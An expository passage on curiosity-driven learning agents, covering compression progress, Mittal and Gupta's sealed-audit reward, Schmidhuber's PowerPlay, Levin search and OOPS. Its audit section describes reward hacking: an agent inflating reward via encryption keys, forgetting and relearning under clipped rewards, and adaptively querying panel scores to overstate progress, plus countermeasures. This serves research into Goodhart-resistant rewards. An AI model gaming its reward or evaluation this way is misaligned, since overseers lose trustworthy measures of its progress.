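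*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) studies how a Bayesian learner should choose its observations. The agent values an action by the information it expects to gain from that action and later ones. But as Herrmann and Schmidhuber note, the computation needed to find the best plan grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, so practical agents have to approximate the plan.

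Information gain and compression progress can differ enormously on the same data. An ideal Bayesian learner that watches a million pseudorandom bits can gain at most 64 bits of information about a 64-bit seed, and it gains nearly all of them at the beginning. A computationally limited compressor that receives the seed at the end saves almost a million bits. Conversely, a learner that begins with no idea of a coin's bias gains about 4 bits from 1,000 flips if the coin turns out to be fair, but its record of the flips gets no shorter. A compressor can also improve by reworking old data, while an ideal Bayesian learner has already drawn every conclusion from that data and can learn only from new data.

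A limit on total information gain therefore doesn't by itself limit compression progress. Even in a world generated by a short, fully known program, an agent with limited computing power may keep finding better ways to describe the program's output.

### Can an agent tell where more progress lies?

The accounting identity doesn't help an agent find suitable data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress on an object predicts future progress. They divide a description of the object into a model, which captures its regularities, and a remainder, which lists the details the model doesn't specify. Adding one bit to the model can usually shorten the remainder by about one bit, so the total length stays about the same. Occasionally a slightly larger model captures a new regularity, and the total drops. The stagnation length is the number of bits the model has gained since the last drop.

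Whether another drop is likely depends on what sort of world produced the object. If the world generates strings at random and favours short ones, the chance of another drop is about 2⁻ˢ, where s is the stagnation length. After 20 bits without a gain, that is about one in a million. (The proof leaves room for an extra factor that grows with the size of the data.)

If the world runs random programs and shows their output, the chance falls at the same exponential rate, but the agent's expected progress is far larger, by a factor that grows with roughly the square of the gap between the length of the current description and the size of the largest model tried. For a gap of 101 bits, that factor is about 2,500. If the world is also more likely to run fast programs, the expected progress is close to zero, because the agent would already have found any fast program.

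The proofs translate model size into computing time using the busy beaver function, the longest time that a halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any computable function, so the running times in the theory are mostly beyond any physical computer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems. They ran about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third, with a limit of 100,000 steps per program. In all three, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last gain grew.

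They conclude that, other things being equal, an agent should work on the object that yielded progress most recently. The size of the last gain matters little in their theory, although many practical methods rely on it. This rule would not protect an agent from the encryption machine, because whenever the machine reveals a key, it has just yielded progress.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also suggest that for progress never to end, a world should have regularities at every scale, so that each discovery uncovers more puzzles. Their examples include the weather, living things and the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that shows new detail at every magnification. A very short program can generate the Mandelbrot set, so an ideal learner would soon exhaust it, while a limited one could keep finding new shortcuts. They leave open how to define a probability distribution that favours such worlds, and without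 one there is no theorem that such a world will keep yielding progress.

### Measuring progress on a sealed audit

The agent can use the encryption machine to inflate its reward because the agent helps choose the data on which its progress is measured. Mittal and Gupta (2026) remove this choice in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody optimizes it.

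Before training begins, somebody fixes an audit, which is a source of test examples that the agent can't select, change or inspect. The audit loss E(θ) is the average cost of encoding the right answers with model θ. The agent may train on anything it likes, but after each update its reward is the old audit loss minus the new one. If the loss rises, the reward is negative. Over T updates, the intermediate losses cancel:

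r(1) + … + r(T) = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

This is the accounting identity without the arrival costs, because the audit never grows. Mittal and Gupta conclude from it that the agent's total reward can be positive only if its audit performance has improved, and that if the loss has a lower limit, the total can never exceed the initial loss minus that limit. A loss in bits can't fall below zero, so a model that starts with a loss of 3 bits per example can earn a total reward of at most 3 bits per example.

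The ceiling is lower if part of the audit is random. Even a perfect forecaster of a fair coin needs an average of 1 bit per flip. A model that initially gives heads a 90 percent chance needs about 1.74 bits, so its reward for learning that the coin is fair is at most 0.74 bits per flip. Mittal and Gupta call the minimum number of bits the entropy floor. They prove that a model that has reached it can get no more reward from the random part of the audit.

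A real audit must use a finite panel of examples, which may not represent the source perfectly. Let Δ be the largest difference between panel loss and true loss for any model that the agent could reach. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate losses cancel and only the first and last remain. Each of these can be wrong by at most Δ, so the agent's total reward can exceed its true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many updates it makes.

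For a list of N models fixed before anyone draws the panel, a standard inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of examples and R is the largest possible loss on one of them. With R = 4.6, a list of 1,000 models, a panel of 512 examples and a 5 percent chance of error, 2Δ is about 0.94. A panel 100 times as large brings it down to about 0.09. In Mittal and Gupta's measurements, the error shrank roughly with the square root of the panel size, as the formula predicts. They also checked the cancellation argument, the 2Δ bound and the entropy floor in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They did not put the inequality for N models through Lean, but its proof is standard.

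### How the guarantee fails

The rewards no longer cancel out if the agent is rewarded for improving but not penalized for getting worse. Suppose a model alternates between a good state with a loss of 2 and a bad state with a loss of 3. Each return to the good state gives a reward of 1, and each lapse gives 0 instead of −1, so the agent can accumulate reward forever by forgetting and relearning the same thing. In the experiment, a reward clipped in this way added up to 1.42, while the true change on the audit was −0.07. Schmidhuber's formula avoids the problem by allowing negative rewards. But his informal description in 2008 mentions a reward only when the number of bits falls, and a programmer who followed it literally would build an agent with this problem.

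Mittal and Gupta also scored progress on the agent's own stream of training data. The reward then added up to between 29 and 30, about 40 times the progress on the sealed audit, which was between 0.72 and 0.74. The ratio was just as large at the lowest setting of bias in the stream as at the middle one, so biased data can't be the main cause of the gap. Much of the gap probably comes from adding up improvements measured on different data each time. At the highest bias setting, the model got slightly worse on the audit.

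This result doesn't carry over directly to Schmidhuber's reward, which covers the whole record and so penalizes the compressor for forgetting. But the agent still influences which data enter the record, and a compressor can get better at compressing an unrepresentative record without getting better at compressing anything else.

A panel loses its value if the model can memorize it. When Mittal and Gupta trained directly on a panel of 24 examples, the model seemed to improve by 2.39 but got worse by 1.50 on fresh examples. An agent can also inflate its measured progress without seeing the panel. In another experiment, an attacker saw only the scores from a panel of 200 examples and submitted 8,000 queries, using earlier scores to choose new updates. In all 20 runs, measured progress on the panel exceeded true progress, by an average of 3.24, although 2Δ was 1.64. That threshold matches the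 formula's value for 8,000 models fixed in advance, but an attacker who adapts to the scores can reach many more.

Simple precautions stopped this attack. Rounding the scores or releasing only one of them reduced the overstatement to zero, and scoring each query on a fresh part of the panel kept it below the threshold. Larger panels also helped, as the attack succeeded in every run with up to 800 examples and in none with 3,200 or more.

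### Does the audited reward help an agent learn?

To test this, Mittal and Gupta gave a model 32 sources of training data. Twenty-four generated learnable puzzles in which the model had to transform a grid of cells, and eight produced pure noise. One algorithm, which shifts training towards sources that have given high rewards, chose among them under several definitions of reward. These included plain prediction error and two established curiosity rewards. Random network distillation (RND) rewards errors in imitating a fixed random network, and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards errors in predicting learned features of the data. Each version trained for 5,000 steps and ran 20 times with different random seeds.

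| How the sources were chosen | Accuracy on active grid cells | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Audited compression progress | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| RND | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| ICM | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Uniformly at random | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| In rotation | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| Learnable sources only | 0.391 | 0% |

Rewarding prediction error led the agent to spend half of its training on noise, as the noisy-TV problem would suggest. Rewarding audited progress did better in all 20 runs and came close to the version that was told in advance which sources were learnable. But it was only slightly more accurate than random choice and spent nearly as much time on noise. ICM spent less time on noise but was less accurate. The experiment supports the claim that the audited reward is hard to mislead, but gives weaker evidence that it speeds up learning. Mittal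 and Gupta describe the lead in accuracy as narrow.

The audit also doesn't measure skill directly, because a model can earn reward for better-judged confidence without solving more puzzles. When the researchers rescaled the confidence of a model's predictions, the loss changed but the number of correct answers did not. They also warn that a sealed audit can't certify that its examples cover everything a user cares about.

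A fixed audit would solve the problem of the encryption machine. If the audit contains no encrypted zeros, learning a key brings no reward unless it helps with something else in the audit. But fixing the audit, which makes the reward trustworthy, also makes the total reward finite. Once the model is as good as it can get on the audit, no further discovery can bring any reward, even if the model still has much to learn about the world.

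Replacing the audit from time to time would allow the reward to continue, because each new audit starts with a new loss to reduce. Somebody would have to keep supplying audits on which the model could still improve. If the agent wrote them itself, it could fill them with encrypted zeros and collect the reward when it received the keys.

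## How does PowerPlay choose its next problem?

A system that writes its own tests can choose ones that make its performance look good. PowerPlay writes its own tests, but it does not add up a reward. What it learns depends on the conditions a task must meet and the order in which the search tries candidates.

### One round of the loop

Before the first round somebody supplies an initial solver, s₀, which may be as simple as a program that always prints 0. Round i begins with the solver s(i−1) and a repertoire of i−1 tasks. In Variant I, the version that forbids forgetting, the system repeats four steps until an attempt succeeds:

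1. A search algorithm generates a candidate program p and gives it a limited amount of time.
2. Task invention: p computes a task T.
3. Solver modification: p computes a changed copy of the solver, q.
4. Correctness demonstration: p tries to show that the old solver fails T, and that q passes T and every task in the repertoire.

If the demonstration fails or the time runs out, the system discards the task and the modification and tries another candidate. If the demonstration succeeds, T joins the repertoire, q becomes the solver s(i), and round i+1 begins.

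The candidate program p writes one task and makes one edit to the solver, the separate program that attempts tasks. To do this, p may read the solver's code, run parts of it and consult the records of earlier rounds. Schmidhuber notes that on an ordinary computer, the edit may only need to change a few bits of the old solver. A designer can also build whole learning algorithms into the language used to write candidates, so that a short p can start a long training run.

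Steps 2 to 4 can come in any order. A candidate may edit the solver first, run the edited version, and then define a task that it solves. If the edited solver q outputs 1 for some input where the old solver output 0, then "output 1 for this input" is a new task, and the only remaining check is that q still has the old skills. Schmidhuber mentions the complaint that scientists often invent problems to suit their methods, and says that PowerPlay formalizes the practice.

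Because PowerPlay can choose its own task, searching for a task and a solver together can be quicker than searching for a solver alone, even though there are far more combinations to try. Almost no edit to the solver helps with a task set by somebody else, but PowerPlay can use any edit that changes the answer to some untested problem and leaves the repertoire intact.

The solver can eventually help with the search. A candidate may give the old solver a description of the current round's goal and use its output as a suggestion for the next task and modification. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't get an invalid task into the repertoire, because candidates must still pass the same demonstration in step 4.

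### When a faster answer is a new problem

The general form of a task is (I, J, t, n). The input I identifies the task to the solver, and the program J inspects the record of the solver's attempt. The solver may take at most t steps, and its code must be shorter than n bits.

The input can include a question as well as data. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it combines the address of an image with a code for a query. For the code 1001, the right answer might be 1 if the image contains a black pixel, and for 0111 it might be 1 if the image shows a cow. The same image can therefore appear in many tasks without the tasks contradicting each other.

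A task includes its limits, so an old problem with a tighter limit can be a new task, as with the copying solver and the limit of 5 steps. PowerPlay can accept such a task once it finds a change to the solver that meets the tighter limit and keeps the old skills. Schmidhuber suggests requiring such gains to exceed a threshold, so that the system doesn't spend many rounds saving one step at a time.

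The size limit applies to the whole solver, and in Variant I every later solver must pass the old tasks within their old limits. Once the repertoire contains a task with n = 500, every later solver must be shorter than 500 bits, however much else it has to learn. A designer who wants the solver to grow must therefore set generous size limits or leave them out.

### Universal search

PowerPlay keeps the first valid combination it finds, so the order of the search largely determines which one it keeps. Schmidhuber prefers universal search, a method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check.

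Suppose we know how to recognize a solution but not which program will produce one. We can't run the possible programs one after another to the end, because the first might never halt. We can't give them all equal time either, because there are infinitely many. Levin's method runs them all side by side and gives each program p a fixed share P(p) of the total time. A common choice is

P(p) = 2^(−L(p))

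where L(p) is the length of the program in bits. Each additional bit halves the share.

The shares must not add up to more than 1. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so if every string counted as a program, the programs of any single length would use up all the available time. The usual remedy is to allow only self-delimiting programs, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another. The shares of such programs never add up to more than 1.

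An ordinary computer can imitate the parallel run by running the programs one at a time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version that goes through the programs in order of length and gives each one its fraction of the current time limit. In PowerPlay's version, the limit doubles whenever all eligible programs have had their turn. At limit T, program p may run for up to P(p) × T steps, and then the system undoes everything p changed.

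Suppose two candidates would both succeed if they had enough time. One is 5 bits long and needs 2,000 steps, and the other is 10 bits long and needs 100. (Real candidates would be much longer.)

| Time limit | Steps for the 5-bit program | Steps for the 10-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 65,536 | 2,048 | 64 |
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 128 |

The 5-bit program succeeds at a limit of 65,536, before the 10-bit program has run for the 100 steps it needs. PowerPlay accepts the task that the 5-bit program invented, even though that program took 20 times as many steps as the 10-bit program needs. The choice depends on the number of steps multiplied by 2^length, which is 64,000 for the 5-bit program and 102,400 for the 10-bit program.

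The ranking is only accurate to within a factor of about two, because the limit doubles each time. If the 10-bit program needed 60 steps instead of 100, both programs could succeed at a limit of 65,536, and PowerPlay would keep whichever it ran first.

The 2,000 steps cover inventing the task, changing the solver and demonstrating that the change is valid. The demonstration can take many steps even for a task that is easy to state. If the old solver halts with a wrong answer after ten steps, the candidate can show the failure by running it for ten steps. But if it keeps running, the candidate may have to run it until the task's time limit, which could be a million steps. The search therefore favours tasks with short time limits and tasks that the old solver gets wrong quickly.

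The "simplest still unsolvable problem" in the paper's subtitle is the one that takes the least computation to find and validate, given what the system has already stored. A person might find that problem hard and others much simpler.

### The price of generality

Universal search comes with a guarantee. If some program p solves problems of size k in f(k) steps, including the check, then the search needs at most a constant multiple of f(k)/P(p) steps, as *The New AI* explains. The factor 1/P(p) does not grow with the size of the problem. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the bound as

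T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A

where T_A is the time that the best specialized solver A takes, ℓ(A) is its length in bits, and T_U is the time that the universal solver takes.

If A is 100 bits long, the factor is about 10^30, so the guarantee is worthless in practice. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes this factor as a limit on the method, which is also effective only when solutions can be checked quickly. The same factor applies to PowerPlay, but PowerPlay can choose problems that short, fast programs can solve. A user with a particular problem can't reduce the factor this way.

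Achille and Soatto also conclude that learning can only add speed, because anyone who can check answers can solve any solvable problem by trying answers until one passes. If PowerPlay's initial solver were a universal searcher that could read the goal test J, it would eventually solve every solvable problem unless its time were limited. Without time limits, then, no solvable problem could count as new for that solver.

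### Building on earlier solutions

Plain universal search starts from scratch on each problem. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) adapts it to a sequence of problems. The system, OOPS, permanently stores every successful program, and later programs can call the stored code or edit copies of it. Suppose a useful routine takes 40 bits to write but only 25 to call. A program that calls it is 15 bits shorter than one that writes it out, which increases its share of the search time by a factor of about 33,000.

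OOPS spends half of its time on programs that continue the most recent successful one and the other half on fresh programs. If the old program is useless for the new problem, this split makes the search take at most twice as long. In Schmidhuber's accounting, repeatedly doubling the time limit adds another factor of two, and undoing the changes that programs make adds a third factor of two. He concludes that, ignoring hardware overheads, OOPS is at most eight times slower than an ideal search that weights programs the same way.

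Schmidhuber tested OOPS on two families of problems. In the first, the system had to write k ones followed by k twos, for every k up to 30. The second was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has more than a billion moves.

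Without practice on the first family, the system could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week on a personal computer. With practice, it took about 0.3 days to solve the first family and another two to three days to find a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. This program begins with instructions that raise the probability of those used in the earlier program, but it does not call that program. The changed probabilities make a suitable continuation much easier to find, and Schmidhuber estimates that they made the search about 1,000 times faster.

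Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that past data share with the solution. By that measure, practising with ones and twos gave the system roughly ten bits of useful information about the puzzle, since 2^10 is 1,024. Their theory also covers language models that work through a problem in text, even though these models are neither deterministic nor programs in the usual sense.

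The experiment shows that the right practice can help a great deal, but Schmidhuber, not the system, chose it. He selected both problem families and their order, provided special instructions for them, and made some of those instructions more probable. He also points out that OOPS has no incentive to save intermediate solutions when given a single hard problem, and that a badly chosen series of exercises can take longer to solve than the hard problem alone.

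PowerPlay uses OOPS to search for candidate programs that write their own exercises. After each round it stores the successful candidate, the task and the new solver where later candidates can read them. The designer may also make successful candidates more probable, which helps if later successes resemble earlier ones. But the search selects exercises that take little computation, whether or not they prepare the solver for something difficult, so the 1,000-fold gain doesn't measure how useful the exercises will be. Schmidhuber also expects useful pieces to become harder to find as the stored programs accumulate.

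### A complete run on two-bit inputs

A small example shows how PowerPlay chooses tasks. The solver reads two bits and prints one, and its time and size limits are too loose to matter. Each task is to print a particular answer to a particular input, so four inputs and two answers give eight possible tasks. I write 11→1 for "answer 1 to input 11".

| Round | New task | Solver after the round | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
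|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11→1 | first bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10→0 | and | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 01→1 | second bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 00→1 | not first, or second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the start, the solver fails all four tasks whose correct output is 1. Suppose the first valid candidate the search finds combines the task 11→1 with a change that makes the solver print the first bit.

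As in the earlier example, generalization has now made 10→1 inadmissible. PowerPlay can't accept 11→0 either. The solver fails it, but no solver can output both 0 and 1 for the same input, so any modification that solved 11→0 would break 11→1. The remaining candidates are 10→0, 01→1 and 00→1.

In round 2 the search picks 10→0 and finds the function "and", which prints 1 only if both bits are 1. The new solver can no longer solve 10→1, which the previous one could. Variant I allows this because it forbids forgetting only tasks in the repertoire, and 10→1 was never added. The original solver had already answered 0 to input 10, but PowerPlay compares each new solver only with the one before it, so a skill that an earlier solver had and lost can count as new.

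The "and" solver already answers 0 to input 01, so 01→1 is a possible new task and 01→0 is not. A solver that prints the second bit solves the new task and keeps both earlier answers. It already answers 0 to input 00, so the only task left is 00→1. The last solver prints 0 for input 10 and 1 for every other input, which gives the required answer in all four cases.

No new input-output task remains, because the solver already passes four of the eight and each of the other four contradicts something in the repertoire. PowerPlay could still look for faster or smaller solvers if the tasks had tighter limits.

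A different order of tasks would also have led to four rounds, because each accepted task settles the answer to one more input. Generalization affected which answers counted as new, but not the number of rounds. If the inputs had 20 bits and the solver could represent every function, then by the same argument there could be more than a million rounds, each with a task that contradicts the current solver's answer to some input.

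Schmidhuber describes two opposing forces. Making the solver smaller tends to improve its generalization, while searching for new tasks means looking for cases where that generalization fails. In the two-bit run nothing rewards a smaller solver, so only the second force applies. But a solver with limited capacity may be unable to learn another arbitrary answer without losing an old one.

### Easy problems before valuable ones

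In the 2013 journal version of the PowerPlay paper, Schmidhuber compares the system with his optimal creative agent, which plans its actions to maximize future compression progress. The two can behave alike if the creative agent may only produce pairs of questions and answers and is rewarded for learning to predict the answer from the question. It will then look for answers that it can't yet predict but can soon learn to, much as PowerPlay looks for tasks that the old solver fails but could pass after a modification that takes little computation.

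PowerPlay never plans ahead. Suppose we measure difficulty as steps times 2^length, and a general method of multiplication has a difficulty of 10^12, while one more arbitrary answer has a difficulty of 10^6. PowerPlay will keep adding arbitrary answers as long as it can find them at a difficulty near 10^6. The creative agent might go a long time without reward to reach multiplication, if it expected enough progress afterwards.

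Schmidhuber replies that PowerPlay should soon run out of easy tasks on general architectures such as recurrent neural networks, whose internal loops let them run many-step computations. He argues this because their capacity is limited and many untried tasks become solvable through generalization. He also considers a solver that gives every new task its own unused part, as a lookup table does. Once storage is full, another task will fit only if several solutions share code. He expects sharing to start much earlier in many systems, because a solution that reuses old code is often easier to find than one written from scratch.

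How soon this happens depends on the programming language. If adding a line to a table takes a very short program and using an existing routine takes a longer one, the search will keep adding lines while there is room. Schmidhuber does not prove that the search will come to favor reuse, and he leaves such questions to experiments with different kinds of solver.

PowerPlay also has only a yes-or-no test for novelty. A modification that provides one new answer adds one task to the repertoire, and so does one that provides a million. The creative agent would get more reward for the larger discovery if it saved more bits. Schmidhuber replies that Variant II, which scores the total cost of all tasks, can make finer distinctions.

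The yes-or-no rule limits the damage from encryption. A candidate could invent a key, encrypt a message, store the key in the solver and propose decrypting the message as a new task. The new solver would succeed within the time limit and the old one would not. But each key adds only one new task, however long the message is, and a candidate that invents long keys has to compete with candidates that take less computation.

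The creative agent's reward also depends on everything it has observed, whereas PowerPlay may discard most of its experience and keep only the tasks it has solved. Schmidhuber suggests storing the full record and allowing its further compression as a task. Compression progress would then be one kind of task among many, and PowerPlay would choose it only when no other available task required less computation.

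Unlike the optimal agent, PowerPlay can run on a computer, but the tradeoff is that it lacks foresight. Each round is feasible only while there is a new task that takes little computation.

### The analogy with Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms is strong enough and a program can list its axioms, some true statement is unprovable in that system. Adding this statement as an axiom gives a stronger system that still proves all the old theorems. The stronger system has its own unprovable truth, so we can repeat the step forever.

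Schmidhuber compares PowerPlay's solver to a procedure for proving theorems, and each task to a theorem. In this analogy, every round makes one previously unprovable theorem provable and keeps the earlier ones provable within their time limits.

Gödel's proof shows how to construct an unprovable statement from the axioms of any suitable system, whereas PowerPlay has to search for its next task and may not find one. PowerPlay also has to check that each change to its program preserves its old skills, because a change can easily destroy them. Gödel's construction needs no such check, because adding an axiom can't invalidate an old proof.

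A PowerPlay task may be unsolvable only within its time limit, whereas Gödel's statement has no proof of any length in the old system. Gödel's statement is also true of numbers, but PowerPlay's tasks don't have to be true. It could have adopted the demand for 0 on input 10 or the demand for 1, and neither is more correct. PowerPlay can also run out of tasks of a given kind. The two-bit system had no input-output tasks left after four rounds, while Gödel's construction always supplies another statement.

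## How does PowerPlay check that old skills survive?

Checking that a changed solver still passes every task in the repertoire is often the slowest part of PowerPlay's correctness demonstration. Schmidhuber expects this check to take much of the system's time.

The obvious method is to test each new solver on every old task. In the round that adds task 101, a successful candidate has to pass 101 tests. The successful candidates of the first 100 rounds need 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 tests in total, and those of the first 1,000 rounds need about 500,000, so ten times as many tasks require about a hundred times as much testing. Failed candidates add to this. The system can discard a candidate at its first failed test, but one that breaks a single old skill may pass dozens of tests before failing one.

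### Proving instead of testing

A proof can cover many tasks at once. Suppose the solver reads the first bit of its input and jumps to one block of code if the bit is 0 and to another if it is 1, and neither block can reach the other. A candidate edits only the second block. If the inputs of all 100 old tasks begin with 0, the new solver never runs the edited code on them, so it still passes all 100 and the candidate doesn't have to run any of them.

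To make such arguments possible, the designer stores axioms in memory that candidates can read but not change. The axioms describe what each instruction does to the solver's state and how much time and storage it uses. Schmidhuber (2003) had already developed this proof method for his self-rewriting program in *Gödel Machines*. There, the searcher builds a proof line by line with a few special instructions. One adds an axiom, another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines, and a third records the current contents of part of the memory as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. Limiting the searcher to these instructions prevents it from writing an invalid proof.

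The Gödel machine's proofs concern its whole future, but PowerPlay only has to prove that a particular program solves a finite list of tasks within their time limits. If the axioms describe the computer completely and the tasks involve no unknown environment, every true claim of this kind can be proved by a step-by-step record of the runs.

But a proof of that sort takes at least as long as the tests it was supposed to replace. Proof search saves time only if it quickly finds a shorter proof. The proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. If they are inconsistent, the system could prove anything, including that a broken solver still works.

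### Recording which parts serve which tasks

*Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2012) describes a simpler approach, in which every connection in a network has a list of the tasks that use it. When a candidate changes the weights (strengths) of some connections, the system retests only the tasks on those connections' lists.

Suppose the repertoire holds 100 tasks and a candidate changes one weight, which serves tasks 4, 17 and 60. The system runs the new solver on those three and on the new task, which makes 4 tests instead of 101. If the candidate also changes a weight that serves tasks 17 and 82, the merged list contains four old tasks, and the total rises to 5 tests. If it changes a weight that all 100 tasks use, the system must run all 101 tests. In the network trained in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012), 110 of the 1,120 connections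 served every task.

After accepting a change, the system updates the lists, since the retested tasks may now run through different connections.

The lists help only if each task leaves many connections unused. In a conventional network, nearly every connection affects every answer, so nearly every connection's list would contain every task. Schmidhuber's network uses neurons that become active only when their input exceeds a threshold, or only when they have the strongest signal in a small group. Most neurons can therefore stay inactive during a task, which leaves their outgoing connections unused.

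In Schmidhuber's procedure, a connection with a weight of zero carries no signal, so it does not count as used and its list of tasks is empty. If a candidate gives it a nonzero weight, it begins to carry signals in every old task that activates the neuron at its start, and the answers to those tasks may change. The system has to retest them too.

### Adding code without changing any

The system can also freeze every component that an earlier solution used, so that candidates can only add new ones. OOPS, the search method that stores successful programs for reuse, already works this way.

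Suppose a stored program of 40 instructions solves tasks 1 to 100, and on each it halts without trying to read a 41st instruction. On task 101 it reaches the end of its code without halting, and the search tries different continuations until one solves the task. The longer program behaves exactly as before on the old tasks because it halts before it reaches the new code, so the system has to test it only on task 101. Schmidhuber proves by induction that the same holds for every later extension.

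This method can't handle every new task. If the old program halts on task 101 with a wrong answer, an extension can't correct it because the added code never runs. The task then requires a new program, which may call old code but can behave differently on old tasks, so it has to pass all 101 tests.

In a still simpler scheme, every task has a number, which always starts the subprogram written for that task. A new subprogram may call earlier ones but can't alter them, so the old tasks stay solved whatever it does. If it halts with an acceptable output that no earlier task produced, the system makes this output the goal of the new task. But old code can never solve a new task by itself, so nothing generalizes from one task to the next. The scheme comes close to a lookup table, although the entries can share subroutines.

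Freezing also keeps inefficient code in the solver. If the system finds a faster method for task 4, it can't change the frozen code to use it. It can only store a new program beside the old one, so the solver keeps growing.

### Why the solver tends to split into modules

The time needed for checking affects which skills the solver learns, because the search counts tests toward each candidate's total running time. Suppose two candidates have programs of equal length. Each test takes 1,000 steps, and the rest of the work takes 2,000. The first candidate changes a weight that serves 3 old tasks, so it needs 4 tests, including one for the new task, and 6,000 steps. The second makes changes that affect 80 old tasks, so it needs 81 tests and 83,000 steps. The search will accept the first long before it finishes checking the second. To be accepted first, the second candidate would need a program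 about four bits shorter, since each bit saved doubles its share of the search time.

Over many rounds, the search therefore favours changes that affect few old skills. The solver tends to split into parts that serve different groups of tasks, even without being designed to. Schmidhuber predicted this effect, and Srivastava and colleagues report signs of it in their network.

The same pressure works against improving a routine that many skills share. A better way of moving a robot's arm might speed up 80 skills, but the system has to retest all 80 before it can accept the change, and under Variant I it would gain only one new task.

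The later paper *One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) deliberately combines skills in one network. A copy of the network first learns a new skill, perhaps by slow trial and error. The main network then trains on recordings of the copy's inputs and outputs, mixed with recordings of older skills "still considered worth memorizing". Schmidhuber expects this to make related skills share subnetworks, which should speed up the learning of further related skills. But a person or a rule must decide which old skills are worth keeping. Training on a recording also only makes the network more likely to reproduce it, so guaranteeing that it does would still require a test.

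### Replaying the past in a changing world

Retesting assumes that the system can set up an old task again. In a deterministic simulation, it can do this by storing the starting state and running the simulation from there. This isn't fully possible for a physical robot, because nobody can restore every detail of the room around it.

For such worlds, Schmidhuber replaces the repeated trial with a replay. While the robot solves a task, the system records every input and action. To check a new solver, it feeds the solver the recorded inputs in order and compares its actions with the recorded ones. The robot doesn't have to move, so a replay often takes fewer resources than a real trial.

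Suppose the recording shows a robot arm reaching a cup in twelve movements. The new solver receives the first camera image and has to output the first movement, then receives the second image, and so on. If it moves left at the third step where the old solver moved right, it fails the check. Moving left may have been better, but the recording can't show whether it was, because the fourth image shows the scene after a move to the right. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a later solver might reach the goal faster in the real world. In general, though, the system can't determine whether the improvement was luck, so it has to require the old actions.

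A new solver passes the replay if it produces the recorded actions when given the recorded inputs. If somebody has since moved the cup, the solver will still pass the replay but will miss the cup. Schmidhuber counts reaching for the moved cup as a different task, and he does the same when the only change is noise in the camera image. Srivastava and colleagues think PowerPlay can eventually find a compact solver that handles all the noisy versions it has encountered.

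A replay is even weaker evidence that a task is new. The old solver may choose different actions when given the inputs from the successful attempt, but those actions might also have led it to the cup. To find out, the system has to let the old solver try the task in the real world, where it could fail through bad luck.

### Variant II

Variant I rejects a change that speeds up ten old tasks if it makes an eleventh take one step more than its limit. Schmidhuber suggests several ways to relax the rule. One lets some self-invented tasks slow down as long as the total running time does not rise. (He writes "does not decrease", which must be a slip.) Variant II goes further and combines the solver's size and its performance on all tasks into one number. His example is

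Cost(s) = L(s) + α Σ [t′(T) − r(T)]

L(s) is the length of solver s in bits, and the sum runs over all tasks so far, including the new one. t′(T) is the time the solver takes on task T, or a fixed maximum t_max if it fails. The reward r(T) counts only if the solver succeeds. The constant α sets how much a step of running time matters compared with a bit of length. Tasks no longer have their own time and size limits.

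For self-invented tasks the reward is a constant larger than t_max, so every solved task lowers the cost. Users can choose other rewards for tasks they supply themselves. In each round the system calculates the cost of the old and the new solver on the same set of tasks, and accepts the change if

Cost(old) − Cost(new) > ε

Here ε is the smallest saving that counts, like the threshold for efficiency gains in Variant I.

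Suppose α is 1, t_max is 100 steps, the reward is 150 and ε is 5. The old solver can do tasks A and B, and the table compares it with two possible replacements.

| Solver | Length in bits | Task A | Task B | New task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 500 | 20 steps | 20 steps | fails | 340 |
| First candidate | 510 | 30 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 150 |
| Second candidate | 500 | fails | 20 steps | 10 steps | 330 |

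The first candidate solves the new task but is longer and slower on task A. Variant I would reject it if task A had a limit of 25 steps, whereas Variant II accepts it with a saving of 190. The second candidate also qualifies, with a saving of 10, although it has forgotten task A completely and solves no more tasks than the old solver did. (Swaps like this can't continue forever without any increase in the number of solved tasks, because each one must reduce the combined length and solving times by more than ε, and that total can't fall below zero.)

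Variant II thus lets the solver reorganize itself, but it no longer protects any particular skill. The solver can lose the ability to solve task A, even if a user needs it, as long as the overall score improves. A user who supplied the task could protect it with a large reward. Schmidhuber also suggests using the lists of dependent tasks to estimate each component's value, and making the valuable components harder to forget.

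### Accepting a small risk of forgetting

Schmidhuber briefly sketches two probabilistic versions. In one, the system estimates the costs in Variant II from a fixed number of real-world trials. It can then discover that a different movement also reaches the cup, which it could never learn from a replay. But it has to assume that the trials are repeatable and that a limited number of them gives a good enough estimate.

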